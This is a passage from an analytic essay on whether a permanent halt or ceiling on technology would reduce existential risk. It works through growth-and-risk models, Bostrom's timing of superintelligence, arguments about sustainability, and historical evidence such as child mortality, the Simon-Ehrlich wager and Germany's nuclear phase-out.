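All of this requires γ, the coefficient of risk aversion, to be above 1. With γ = 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t even under the best policy, so the total risk is infinite. With γ below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that acceleration can then shorten civilisation's life expectancy. Halting at a low technology level might carry a much smaller hazard than continued growth would eventually bring. The value of γ is uncertain. It moved Jones's stopping date from 4.5 to 40 years,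 and here it determines whether long-term survival is possible at all.

### Doubts about the time of perils

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines the reasons people give for expecting risk to fall. Those who think risk is high today usually blame new technology with unprecedented destructive power. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising unless something changes.

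Thorstad considers the rising-and-falling curve among the best arguments for such a change, but he has several objections. One concerned an early version by Aschenbrenner alone, in which consumption caused the danger. Thorstad argued that the risks of engineered pandemics and rogue AI come mainly from technological growth. In the later model, the hazard rises with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this model withstands his criticism.

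His asteroid example is harder to answer. More workers cannot stop a large asteroid with today's technology, so full protection would require research into deflection. But people could also use deflection technology to steer an asteroid towards Earth, and some of those most worried about extinction think developing it would be a bad idea. In such a case, spending more does not make people safer. The later model assumes that it does, by setting β above α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if β were no larger than α, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

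Another objection is that real governments are not ideal planners. Safety from extinction benefits everybody, so a country with 5 percent of the world's people receives about 5 percent of the benefit of its spending on it and would rather let others pay. Short election cycles worsen this problem. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman added that fear of conquest can drive states to build dangerous weapons no matter how rich they are. If he is right, richer states might just run a more expensive arms race. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but think the failure would have to be severe and lasting.

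Thorstad also doubts that settling other planets would end the danger soon. It would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but such natural risks are a small part of the total. He cites Ord's estimates for roughly the next hundred years, which put natural risk at one in 10,000 and total risk at one in six. A few colonists on Mars would hardly hinder a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth.

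These doubts weaken the case for continued progress, though they do not make a halt safe. Suppose the hazard is now 0.1 percent a year and, with continued progress, doubles every century forever. A society that keeps advancing then has an even chance of lasting about 250 years, while one that halts now has an even chance of lasting about 690. Both eventually perish, but halting adds more than four centuries, which is a gain if, as Ord argues, it matters when humanity ends.

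### Danger from the steps themselves

The formula that adds up the risk at each level of technology leaves out transition risk, the danger that comes from new developments. As with Bostrom's urn, a slowdown may only postpone this risk, but a halt avoids it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that a complete halt is the safest path when transition risk is the only danger.

When existing technology is dangerous too, the safest growth rate is typically above zero, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the December 2025 version of their study that it "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces cumulative risk. According to a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), rapid experimentation can be disproportionately dangerous, in which case going faster than a certain speed adds risk. But the safest speed is still above zero as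 long as existing technology poses any danger.

An invented example shows why. Safety lies 100 points of technology away. Existing technology carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year until society gets there, and new inventions add 0.025 percent a year times the square of the speed in points per year. At speed r the journey takes 100/r years, so

X = (100/r) × (0.001 + 0.00025r²).

A society that gains a tenth of a point a year needs a thousand years to arrive and has a 37 percent chance of doing so. The chance rises to 88 percent at one point a year, peaks at 90 percent at two, and falls to 77 percent at ten. The best speed would fall from two points a year to 0.2 if existing technology were only a hundredth as dangerous, and to zero only if it were completely safe.

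2PM draws the much bolder lesson that risk "is outrun", but in the example, a society moving at ten points a year is less likely to survive than one moving at one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their result is no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the society they model safer.

The example also assumes that technological progress can eventually lead to safety. If each further advance in technology brought new danger forever, no rate of progress would lead to survival, and a halt would at least avoid the later inventions. So the finding that the safest rate is positive depends on the same hope that Thorstad questions.

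### Using up what a society lives on

In the models, a society at a fixed level of technology faces a fixed hazard, but MacAskill's example in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) suggests that the danger could be worse. A world stuck with 1920s technology would have kept burning coal and oil without a good substitute, damaging the climate until the fuel ran out. He thinks stagnation today could similarly leave humanity in an unsustainable state, able to build terrible weapons but unable to defend itself against them.

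Even constant use of a material can exhaust it. Suppose a halted society recycles its metals every 20 years and loses 5 percent each time. After 1,000 years, or 50 rounds, it would have less than 8 percent of the original stock. If it lost only 1 percent each round, it would still have 61 percent, but raising recovery from 95 to 99 percent may take the kind of invention that a ceiling forbids. A halt at today's level would be easier to sustain than one in the 1920s, because nuclear, solar and wind power now exist, but it is much less clear whether it could last for thousands of years.

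MacAskill mostly worries about stagnation that nobody chose. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, traces this fear to the view that ideas get harder to find while populations shrink. He objects that it relies on economic models by Jones, who did not present them as forecasts. Unlike MacAskill's stagnant world, a society that halted on purpose could decide to start inventing again if a metal ran short, provided it still had people who knew how.

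The physicist Tom Murphy doubts that going back would help. In *Unsustainable Goose Chases*, he asks whether people could return to the way of life of 1990, the 1950s, 1900 or 1800 and sustain it. Twentieth-century living depended on fossil fuels, and solar panels and wind turbines also need mined materials. By 1800 Britain was importing large amounts of wood because it had cut down so much of its own, and by 1900 forests covered only 5 percent of the country. Ancient cities wore out their soils. He argues that even simple farming slowly drains minerals from the ground, and that irrigation leaves salt behind. He thinks hunting and gathering may have been the only sustainable way of life, but he isn't sure.

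Murphy lists about 35 recorded extinctions per century between 1600 and 1800, 130 in the nineteenth century, and a rate of 385 per century between 1950 and 1990. Part of the rise must come from better record-keeping, though he thinks naturalists have watched closely enough for the recent figures to be reliable. The evidence from timber is weaker, because imports show that Britain used more wood than it grew, but not that one billion people living that way would deforest the planet.

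His standard is also extremely strict, since he counts a way of life as unsustainable if it wears nature down over thousands of years. Hardly any seriously proposed ceiling would be low enough to meet it. But he does not support MacAskill's case either, because he expects more energy and better machines to speed up the destruction. Replacing a petrol chainsaw with an electric one, he writes, is pointless if people use it to saw off the branch they are standing on. He objects to how much people take from nature, and a ceiling on technology would not limit that unless society also capped material use, as Daly proposed.

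### Can a halted society make itself safer?

One reply to these arguments is that other kinds of progress could continue if technology stopped. Governments could dismantle weapons, inspect laboratories and improve their treaties without new technology. *‘Existential Risk and Growth’ Deep Dive #3*, which discusses Aschenbrenner's early model, suggests a variant of it in which wisdom grows for reasons other than economic growth. It also suggests that a civilisation might be quite safe if it knew how to make nuclear weapons but never built them.

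Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply the best mathematical support for this reply themselves, in a counterexample to their own result. They suppose that safety improves with time and not with technology, so that

δ = A / (1 + t)².

If technology stays at A = 1, cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. If technology grows with the square root of 1 + t, the chance falls to 14 percent. If it grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, survival is impossible. Standing still is the safest choice here because society becomes wiser at the same pace whether or not it invents anything.

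A halted society's chance of surviving indefinitely depends on how fast its hazard, the annual risk of catastrophe, falls. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent and falls by 1 percent of its current value each year, the cumulative hazard X never exceeds 0.1 and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 90 percent. If it falls by only 0.1 percent of its current value each year, the chance is 37 percent. If the hazard stops falling at some level above zero, catastrophe is again certain, though perhaps very distant.

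Thorstad's doubts about wisdom also apply here. He estimates that uniting all nations would make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge, since several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people. Even if that cut the hazard twentyfold, from 0.1 to 0.005 percent a year, the halted society would have a 61 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years, which is well short of permanent safety.

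MacAskill fears that a society that stood still would become less wise. Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022) quotes his argument that without economic growth people would have much less reason to think critically, and that values "favouring hierarchy and conformity" would spread. Schliesser thinks MacAskill neglects institutions. One of MacAskill's examples of an open-minded age is ancient China's Hundred Schools of Thought, which was also the Warring States period, and Schliesser believes that the absence of an empire helps different values survive. That suggests a society could stay open-minded without rapid invention. It offers less support for a worldwide ceiling, which might need something like an empire to enforce it.

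The rest of society would also keep changing. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power. Demand for electricity kept growing, so delaying reactors led to more use of coal. A general halt would at least prevent people from replacing one new technology with another, but changes in population and demand, and the spread of existing weapons, could still change the hazard. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* treats the same history as less worrying, because regulation of nuclear power probably slowed American growth but other industries continued to innovate. That point holds for a limit on one technology, but a general ceiling would stop innovation in those other industries too.

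In two recent models of AI development, safety research can continue while capability stands still. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a pause ends the danger from new steps in capability, while the danger from existing systems continues but falls as safety knowledge grows. The assumed chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75 percent, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. A year-long pause just before those three months would raise the chance of getting through them without catastrophe from about 35 to 69 percent, not counting the danger during the pause itself.

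*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) subtracts the danger of standing still from the benefit of a pause. A month's pause is worthwhile when the growth in safety knowledge during that month, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, is larger than the hazard of the month itself. If safety research adds 5 percent to knowledge in a month and the hazard ahead is 1, the pause reduces that hazard by 0.05, which justifies a monthly hazard of up to about 5 percent. Without research, the pause adds the month's hazard and reduces none of the hazard ahead.

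These models limit only AI capability and let safety knowledge grow freely, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's A includes vaccines, disease detection and even advances in game theory that make nuclear war less likely. If a ceiling applied to this A, a society could use its existing defences more widely but could not invent better ones. If the ceiling exempted defensive research, the society could respond to new dangers, but someone would have to decide whether a project on asteroid deflection or a dangerous virus counted as defence. Von Neumann thought that nobody could maintain that distinction for long.

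## What a permanent halt would give up

Even if a halted society could keep itself safe, it would never benefit from what it might have invented next. Estimates of that loss differ enormously, mainly because some include only people alive today and others also include everyone who might live later.

### The future that never happens

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives one of the largest estimates. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each star, 10^23 people could be alive at once, and every second of delay in settling those stars would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom estimated that the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second if computers could run human minds.

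Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of a million years would lose only a small part of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. He estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, a 50-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by as little as one in 20 million.

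An online encyclopedia entry, also called *Astronomical waste*, separates the loss from delayed expansion from the loss from failed expansion, and a permanent halt is a failure. Leaving aside the danger of waiting, a halt that people lift after 10,000 years would lose only as much as adding 0.001 percentage points of existential risk, but one that they never lift would lose nearly everything. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom accordingly listed a permanent plateau short of "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is feasible, as a kind of existential catastrophe. The objection therefore has much less force against a ceiling that later generations are free to raise.

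The objection also assumes that a good life counts for as much when trillions of others exist, and for nearly as much when it comes millions of years from now. Bostrom says some discounting of the future would not change his conclusion, but an ordinary constant rate would. At 1 percent a year, 10^38 lives lived 10,000 years from now count for far less than one life today. A further assumption is that creating happy people is good in itself. On a "person-affecting" view, under which only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway count, nobody loses out by never coming into existence.

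In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) reply that this way of thinking presupposes a contested idea of human potential. They trace this idea to transhumanism (the belief that moving beyond present human bodies and minds has value), total utilitarianism (that we should maximise the sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now). They point out that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers both a nuclear war that soon kills everyone and a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress. They think many people would find it odd to group these together.

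Total utilitarians group a permanent halt with extinction because a halted Earth would achieve almost none of the possible total well-being. Our supercluster might hold 10^23 people, and ten billion people on one planet are a ten-trillionth of that. Somebody who cares more about how good lives are than about how many there are could call a billion years on a halted Earth a triumph.

Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular moral view may still be correct, but they object that basing decisions about everyone's future on values few people hold is risky and undemocratic. This is a good reason not to assume that a halt is equivalent to extinction. A halt would still involve losses, since even a person who rejects all three beliefs can regret the vaccines that nobody will invent.

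### What people now alive would lose

The 2003 paper noted that a person-affecting view could favour faster development if people now alive might survive long enough to benefit from advanced technology. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applied this argument to AI that far surpasses human abilities. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such an AI could develop treatments that reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

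In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If the AI works, everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and they live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, which happens with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching it now gives people a longer expected life than never launching it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent.

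That figure is a break-even point, and it would be strange to accept a risk close to it. At a risk of 96 percent, expected life is 56 years, which is more than 40, but that average combines a 4 percent chance of living 1,400 years with a 96 percent chance of dying immediately. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of the population that dies. Under that reading, the model implies that it is acceptable to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest can live for 1,400 years.

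The 97 percent figure is a break-even risk, not an estimate of how dangerous AI is, and it depends heavily on how many years AI would add to people's lives. If AI would add only 20 years, the break-even risk is 33 percent. If people discount future years at 3 percent, as they do in some of Bostrom's later models, the figure for the 1,400-year case falls to 44 percent.

Above all, the simplest model offers only two options, now or never. The next one lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Rearranging Bostrom's formula shows that they should launch when the risk has fallen to

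P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (0.0007), and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk. For a risk that starts at 50 percent, this gives the following waits.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
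| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best wait is longest when research moves at a moderate pace. Very fast research soon makes the launch safe enough, and when research is very slow, people die faster than the risk falls. In the 10 percent row, launching immediately gives an expected 700 years of life, and waiting 9.4 years gives about 910. So under the same assumptions, launching at a 97 percent risk is better than never launching, but launching at a 50 percent risk is a mistake if research is making reasonable progress.

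Changing other assumptions shifts the launch date, but not drastically. In the 10 percent row, discounting the future at 3 percent lengthens the wait to about 11 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to just under 7 years. It never falls below about 3.6 years, however good that life is, because a better life also gives people more reason to make sure they reach it. Bostrom also allows for people valuing extra years less when they already have many, which makes them more cautious.

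People of different ages would want different dates. In this example, without discounting, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years.

All these waits are too short because the model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. That rate gives an average of 40 remaining years of life, but 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model assumes. If the death rate stayed at 0.8 percent, the best wait in the 10 percent row would be nearly 20 years. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait is between 9 and 20 years.

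### Why a short, late pause does well

Safety research may reduce the risk faster at some times than at others. Bostrom expects moderate progress until a sufficiently capable system exists, then a burst of very fast progress once researchers can study that system and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow again after they solve the easier problems.

In a hypothetical case, the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready. Three months of work on the system halves the risk to 10 percent, and another year halves it to 5 percent. After that, each year removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. Even with the model's high death rate, the first three months remove 10 percentage points of risk while 0.6 percent of people die of other causes. The following year removes 5 points while 2.5 percent die. A further year would remove only a quarter of a point while another 2.5 percent die, so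 the best pause lasts about 15 months. In many of Bostrom's cases the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and it is sometimes worth hurrying through the stage before the system is ready so that this more productive work can begin sooner.

He also models tests that give imperfect evidence of how dangerous a system is. The best plan is then to launch earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

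A short pause could turn into a permanent halt. Bostrom compares a society that keeps rescheduling the launch to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. This could happen even if everyone is consistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, they may always prefer to wait a few decades, and by then a new group with decades to spare will have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but that a single dominant developer or an international authority might put off the launch indefinitely.

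What a permanent halt would give up depends heavily on whether it covers all technology or only AI. Bostrom calculates that if other medical advances cut age-related decline by 90 percent, waiting 50 years for advanced AI would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does today. A ban on advanced AI alone would still allow such advances, but a general ceiling would prevent them, and people would go on dying at roughly the present rate.

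### Whose interests and whose consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the push for acceleration he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He cares about future generations, but the paper's model counts only the well-being of people alive today. He also doubts that the model captures what those people want. He expects most of them would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom does not discuss consent.

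Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which a writer lets readers draw a bold conclusion but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold conclusion is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that Bostrom was only exploring an assumption.

Bostrom has told critics that he does not regard the person-affecting view as correct or complete. He thinks it may deserve some influence within a broader moral view, like one party in a parliament, and notes that his earlier papers explored the opposite assumption in the same way. He also argues that governments act much more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. In the paper, he writes that love for children and grandchildren is a reason to wait, while love for parents and grandparents is a reason to hurry. He adds that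 the paper's models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

These are reasonable defences of the research, but they leave the 97 percent figure a weak guide to policy. We can add a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year to the example in which the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival should then wait until the launch risk is about 0.9 percent, which takes 38 years instead of 9. In Bostrom's model, about 60 percent of the people alive at the start would have died by then.

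Neither of these people wants a permanent halt. If research could never lower the risk below 50 percent, the person-affecting calculation would still favour launching. So would the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, since a 50 percent chance of a settled supercluster is worth vastly more than a halted Earth. The halt appeals mainly to someone who thinks a long, modest human future is nearly as good as a vast one. Cremer and Kemp say the dominant definition wrongly dismisses that kind of future.

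Häggström's demand for consent is harder to answer, but it applies to a halt as well. A world authority that permanently stopped medical progress would be deciding for patients who never agreed to go without a cure.

### Growth that compounds

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a case for growth that doesn't depend on superintelligence or the settlement of other galaxies. After a century of 1 percent annual growth, the counterpart of a person earning $50,000 today would earn about $135,000. With 2 percent growth, the figure would be about $360,000, and with no growth it would still be $50,000. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen compares such growth to the "Crusonia plant", an imaginary crop that yields more in every period. Its total yield eventually exceeds that of any plant that doesn't keep growing, however attractive the other plant may be.

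Income grows much faster than well-being. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, the sevenfold increase is still worth nearly three doublings, and a halt would give up a great deal. On Jones's more sharply curved scale, with γ = 2, the same increase raises the value of a year only from 6 to just under 6.9, so a halt would give up about an eighth of the value of each later year.

Cowen's principle also has more qualifications than the plant suggests. He wants to maximise sustainable growth in "Wealth Plus", which counts leisure as well as income, without destabilising society and within the limits of almost inviolable rights. A review in Democracy Journal quotes his view that people should prefer a growth path that is "consistently higher than the other over time", and argues that this is too vague to show when an effective climate policy is worth slower growth. A ceiling raises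 the same difficulty, because the principle cannot rank an economy that grows for 80 years and then collapses against one that stands still, since neither is consistently higher.

Kogelmann (2022), in *We Must Always Pursue Economic Growth*, defends growth indirectly, without assuming that it makes rich people better off. He argues that growth tends to arise from inclusive institutions, open inquiry and "bourgeois dignity", meaning social respect for commerce and innovation. To stop growth, a country would have to interfere with these conditions, which are worth having for their own sake.

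In *Must We Always Pursue Economic Growth?*, Carroll (2023) answers that this doesn't establish a duty to pursue growth. By analogy, someone may have good reason to buy peanut butter, bananas and bread because each is delicious, without being obliged to make a sandwich. Kogelmann's argument also gives a country that is already growing no reason to grow faster. Carroll contrasts this with Cowen's principle, which does call for faster growth but might then require rich countries to buy oil from oppressive regimes.

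Carroll still finds Kogelmann's argument against deliberately stopping growth compelling, and that is the part relevant to a ceiling. But the argument assumes that no reason is strong enough to justify altering those conditions, a premise Carroll says Kogelmann neither states nor defends. A serious risk of extinction would be an obvious candidate for such a reason. The argument is also stronger against some limits than others. Daly's quotas on resource extraction would leave scientists free to study what they liked, but a ceiling on technology would have to restrict either their research or its use.

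### When progress brings the end closer

Cowen's plant never dies, and progress can also continue forever in many economic models. In his essay on advancing progress, Ord asks what changes if humanity's future has an end.

Suppose the quality of life in four successive years is 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 10, and then humanity ends. If all progress came a year earlier and the end date were fixed, perhaps because an asteroid is on its way, the four years would be worth 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the total would rise to 14. But if progress itself causes the end, for example through a weapon that people build on reaching level 4, the end would also come a year earlier. The remaining years would be worth 2, 3 and 4, and the total would fall to 9, because people would lose the year worth 1 without gaining a better one.

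Rising living standards do not by themselves show that faster progress is good, because that depends on what will eventually end humanity. Economists can avoid the problem by discounting the future, but Ord finds this troubling because the case for progress would then rest on impatience and on neglecting the people alive when humanity ends.

The totals of 10 and 9 both come from societies that progress all the way to level 4, so the fall from one to the other does not make a halt better than progress. A society that halted at level 1 and still ended after four years would total only 4. If halting removed the cause of the end, the society would have to last more than ten years at level 1 to exceed 10. If it halted at level 3 instead, its first five years would be worth 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, a total of 12, so surviving one year longer than the society that kept progressing would be enough to give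 it the higher total.

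## The record of past progress and the case for continued innovation

Opponents of a ceiling appeal to the past more often than to comparisons of possible futures, such as Ord's totals. People in 1800, 1900 or 1950 could all have found reasons to stop developing technology. Opponents argue that stopping would have been a mistake each time, so it would probably be a mistake now.

### Ceilings at earlier dates

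More than a third of children born in 1800 died before the age of five, according to Our World in Data's *How child mortality has declined in the last two centuries* (2018). Another page on the site puts the share at around 43 percent in 1800, 22.5 percent in 1950 and 4.5 percent in 2015. At the 1800 rate, about 56 million of the roughly 130 million children now born each year would die before turning five, instead of about 6 million. Average life expectancy worldwide rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*. Extreme poverty is harder to measure for times when few people earned wages, but the usual estimates put it at between three quarters and nine tenths of humanity in the early nineteenth century and about a tenth today.

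A ceiling set in 1800 would plainly have been a disaster. The effect of a later ceiling is less clear, because existing inventions could still have spread. In 1950, fewer than 4 percent of children in Sweden and the United States died, already a lower rate than the world average in 2015. Poor countries could in principle have matched that rate with the technology of 1950, but later inventions made it much cheaper to do so. The measles vaccine, which dates from 1963, saved nearly 94 million lives over 50 years, according to a 2024 study led by the World Health Organization.

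A ceiling set in 1935 would have prevented nuclear weapons, but also that vaccine and mass-produced penicillin. So far, it seems that such a ceiling would have done more harm than good, since the medicines have saved far more people than the weapons have killed. The weapons still exist, though, and future deaths from them could change that judgment.

### Limits that moved

Earlier generations also argued for limits, and their forecasts mostly failed. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons calculated that if British coal use kept growing by 3.5 percent a year, it would rise from about 84 million tons in 1861 to more than 2,600 million in 1961. He knew the mines could never supply that much, and he concluded that Britain's growth would have to end as coal became more expensive. He was right that coal production could not keep growing at that rate. British output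 peaked in 1913 at just under 300 million tons and was about a third lower by 1961. But by then the British were more than twice as rich as in his day, partly because of oil, which he had dismissed as too scarce to replace coal.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the following decade. Instead, new varieties of wheat helped India raise its wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich and two colleagues that $1,000 worth of five metals would be cheaper in 1990, after inflation. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

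The result of the wager depended heavily on its dates, though people often treat it as a test of whether resources are running out. Metal prices were unusually high in 1980, after a decade of commodity booms. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski (2010) replayed the bet over the ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Over ten years, prices depend more on booms and slumps than on how much metal is left, so a win for either side would not have proved much about scarcity.

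The environmental scientist Vaclav Smil gives a more general reason for caution in his book *Growth*. Growth often follows an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then levelling off, but people living through a flat stretch cannot tell whether it is the top of one curve or the bottom of the next. Oil production seemed to have peaked in the 1970s, until horizontal drilling and fracking started a new rise. A reviewer in The New Atlantis jokes that predictions of collapse are "never wrong, only early". He or she rejects Smil's call for global limits but accepts that past success does not rule out a future collapse.

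Most of these forecasts went wrong because technology changed. If inventors had stopped work in 1865, Britain might well have run short of cheap energy, much as Jevons feared. So the failed forecasts are good evidence against halting technology to save resources. The review adds that less technology can mean more damage to nature. It cites a 2012 study in which the average West African's diet required as much land as the average northern European's but provided fewer calories and much less protein.

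This record doesn't bear directly on Bostrom's black balls, because Jevons and Ehrlich worried that people would invent too little to escape a limit, while Bostrom worries about what they will invent. If anything, a history of underestimating inventors is a reason to expect dangerous inventions sooner too.

### Soluble problems and unforeseen dangers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that past progress reflects a general principle about knowledge, that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow once they know how. Problems are therefore soluble, but he thinks they are also inevitable. Every way of life, he argues, eventually meets a problem that its existing knowledge cannot solve, so the only lasting protection is to keep creating knowledge. He expects static societies, which preserve their customs by suppressing criticism and new ideas,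 to fail sooner or later, when a plague or a change in climate requires something they have never tried.

If Deutsch is right, a ceiling cannot make a society safe. But a soluble problem may not be solved in time. For example, a defence might take 20 years to develop when the attack comes in ten. Deutsch accepts that nothing guarantees success. His claim about static societies is also easier to defend for single societies than for humanity as a whole, which survived for some 300,000 years while its tools hardly changed from one generation to the next. During that time, people had no way to stop an asteroid, but they also lacked the means to engineer a virus.

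In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies relied too much on anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) and too little on resilience (coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them). He thought that demanding proof of safety before anybody tries anything would block the discoveries that make people safer.

Suppose a society can think of 100 dangers, two of which will happen. It can afford either to prevent ten of the 100 or to build hospitals, reserves and spare capacity that halve the damage from any of them. If it picks the ten at random, prevention removes a tenth of the expected damage, while general capacity removes half. Prevention is better only if forecasters can choose ten that include, on average, more than half of the dangers that will happen. Wildavsky therefore favoured anticipation, or preventing specific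 dangers in advance, for dangers that people understand well.

The example assumes that the disaster leaves survivors who can use the hospitals. Resilience does not help if a disaster kills everyone, so Wildavsky's argument works well for new drugs, dams and pesticides, but badly for the few inventions that most worry advocates of a ceiling.

### What no planner can know

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that the case for freedom rests largely on ignorance. Nobody knows in advance which experiments will succeed, so a society should let many people follow their own ideas and copy what works. Virginia Postrel applied this reasoning to technology in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). She called supporters of this view dynamists and its opponents stasists. The stasists included people who wanted to return to an older way of life and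 technocrats who welcomed change only if experts controlled it.

In many cases, research with no obvious importance has later proved useful. In the 1960s the microbiologist Thomas Brock studied bacteria that live in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park. An enzyme from one of them later made it practical to copy DNA automatically, a method that laboratories use in medical tests, criminal investigations and most of modern genetics. A committee that funded only research of obvious importance would probably not have funded Brock's work.

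Hayek's argument from ignorance is a serious problem for a general ceiling, which would give up discoveries whose value nobody can estimate. It is less of a problem for a ban on one line of research, such as making a known virus more contagious, because a planner needs to know only that the likely harm is large and the likely benefit small. The argument also applies to harms, because if nobody can tell which discoveries will be useful, the catastrophic ones are just as hard to predict. Trial and error can safely separate the two only when errors are small.

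### What research returns

In 2020, Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones) and Lawrence Summers estimated the average return on research by asking what would happen if a country stopped all research for a year. The United States would save the 2.7 percent of national income that it spends on research. If research drives all growth in income per person, income would be about 1.8 percent lower in every later year. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, that permanent loss is worth 36 percent of a year's income (1.8/0.05). The benefit of a year of research is therefore about 13 times its cost.

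Some economic growth has causes other than research, and research takes time to pay off. Allowing for a ten-year delay alone cuts the estimated ratio of research's benefits to its costs to about 8. Jones and Summers thought that even cautious assumptions rarely bring the ratio below 4, and that counting better health could raise it above 20. These figures are averages over all research, including much that leads nowhere. They leave out the chance of catastrophe, so they count against a ceiling only if that chance is small enough to ignore.

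### What one restraint cost

Economists have rarely measured the cost of holding a technology back, but they have for nuclear power in Germany. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government shut down more than half of the country's nuclear capacity within a few years. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the shutdowns. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In an early version of their study, they estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from some 1,100 extra deaths a year due to air pollution. In the version published in 2022, their estimate was €3 billion to €8 billion.

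The dispute is partly about how much protection the closures gave against accidents. If a major accident would cost €500 billion, closures costing €3 billion a year would be justified only if the closed reactors together had at least a 0.6 percent chance of causing one each year. By 2011 the world had seen two accidents on the scale of Fukushima in roughly 15,000 years of reactor operation, which suggests a yearly chance of about 0.13 percent for ten reactors. Supporters of the phase-out also say that it encouraged investment in wind and solar power. If so, the lost electricity did less harm than a comparison with coal suggests.

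Germany stopped using a technology that it still knew how to build, so its technology level did not fall. The loss could be measured from hourly data only because the technology already existed. A ceiling would prevent inventions that nobody has made, so there are no such data for measuring what would be lost.

### Science against engineered pandemics

To weigh the benefits of science against this danger, Clancy compares the world as it is with one that pauses science for a year. Without the pause, people end up slightly richer and healthier, but they enter the "time of perils" a year earlier. This is his term for a period when small groups can engineer deadly viruses.

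He introduces the calculation with a parent who can delay science by a year. Her child and grandchild would each have lifetime well-being U. An extra year of danger gives the child a chance d of dying, and then the grandchild is never born, so the cost is 2dU. Science takes decades to reach most people, so only the grandchild benefits. Higher income raises the grandchild's lifetime well-being by about 0.125 percent and a longer life by 0.26 percent. Cost and benefit are equal when

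2d = 0.125% + 0.26%,

which gives d of about 0.2 percent. If the danger kills fewer people than that each year, the parent should let science go ahead.

The full model adds population growth and realistic delays. Clancy allows 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and another 54 for the technology to reach the average person. A dangerous virus, by contrast, could spread worldwide within months. He also assumes a 2 percent chance each year that something like advanced AI changes the world so much that past trends are no longer a guide. He measures value in units of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

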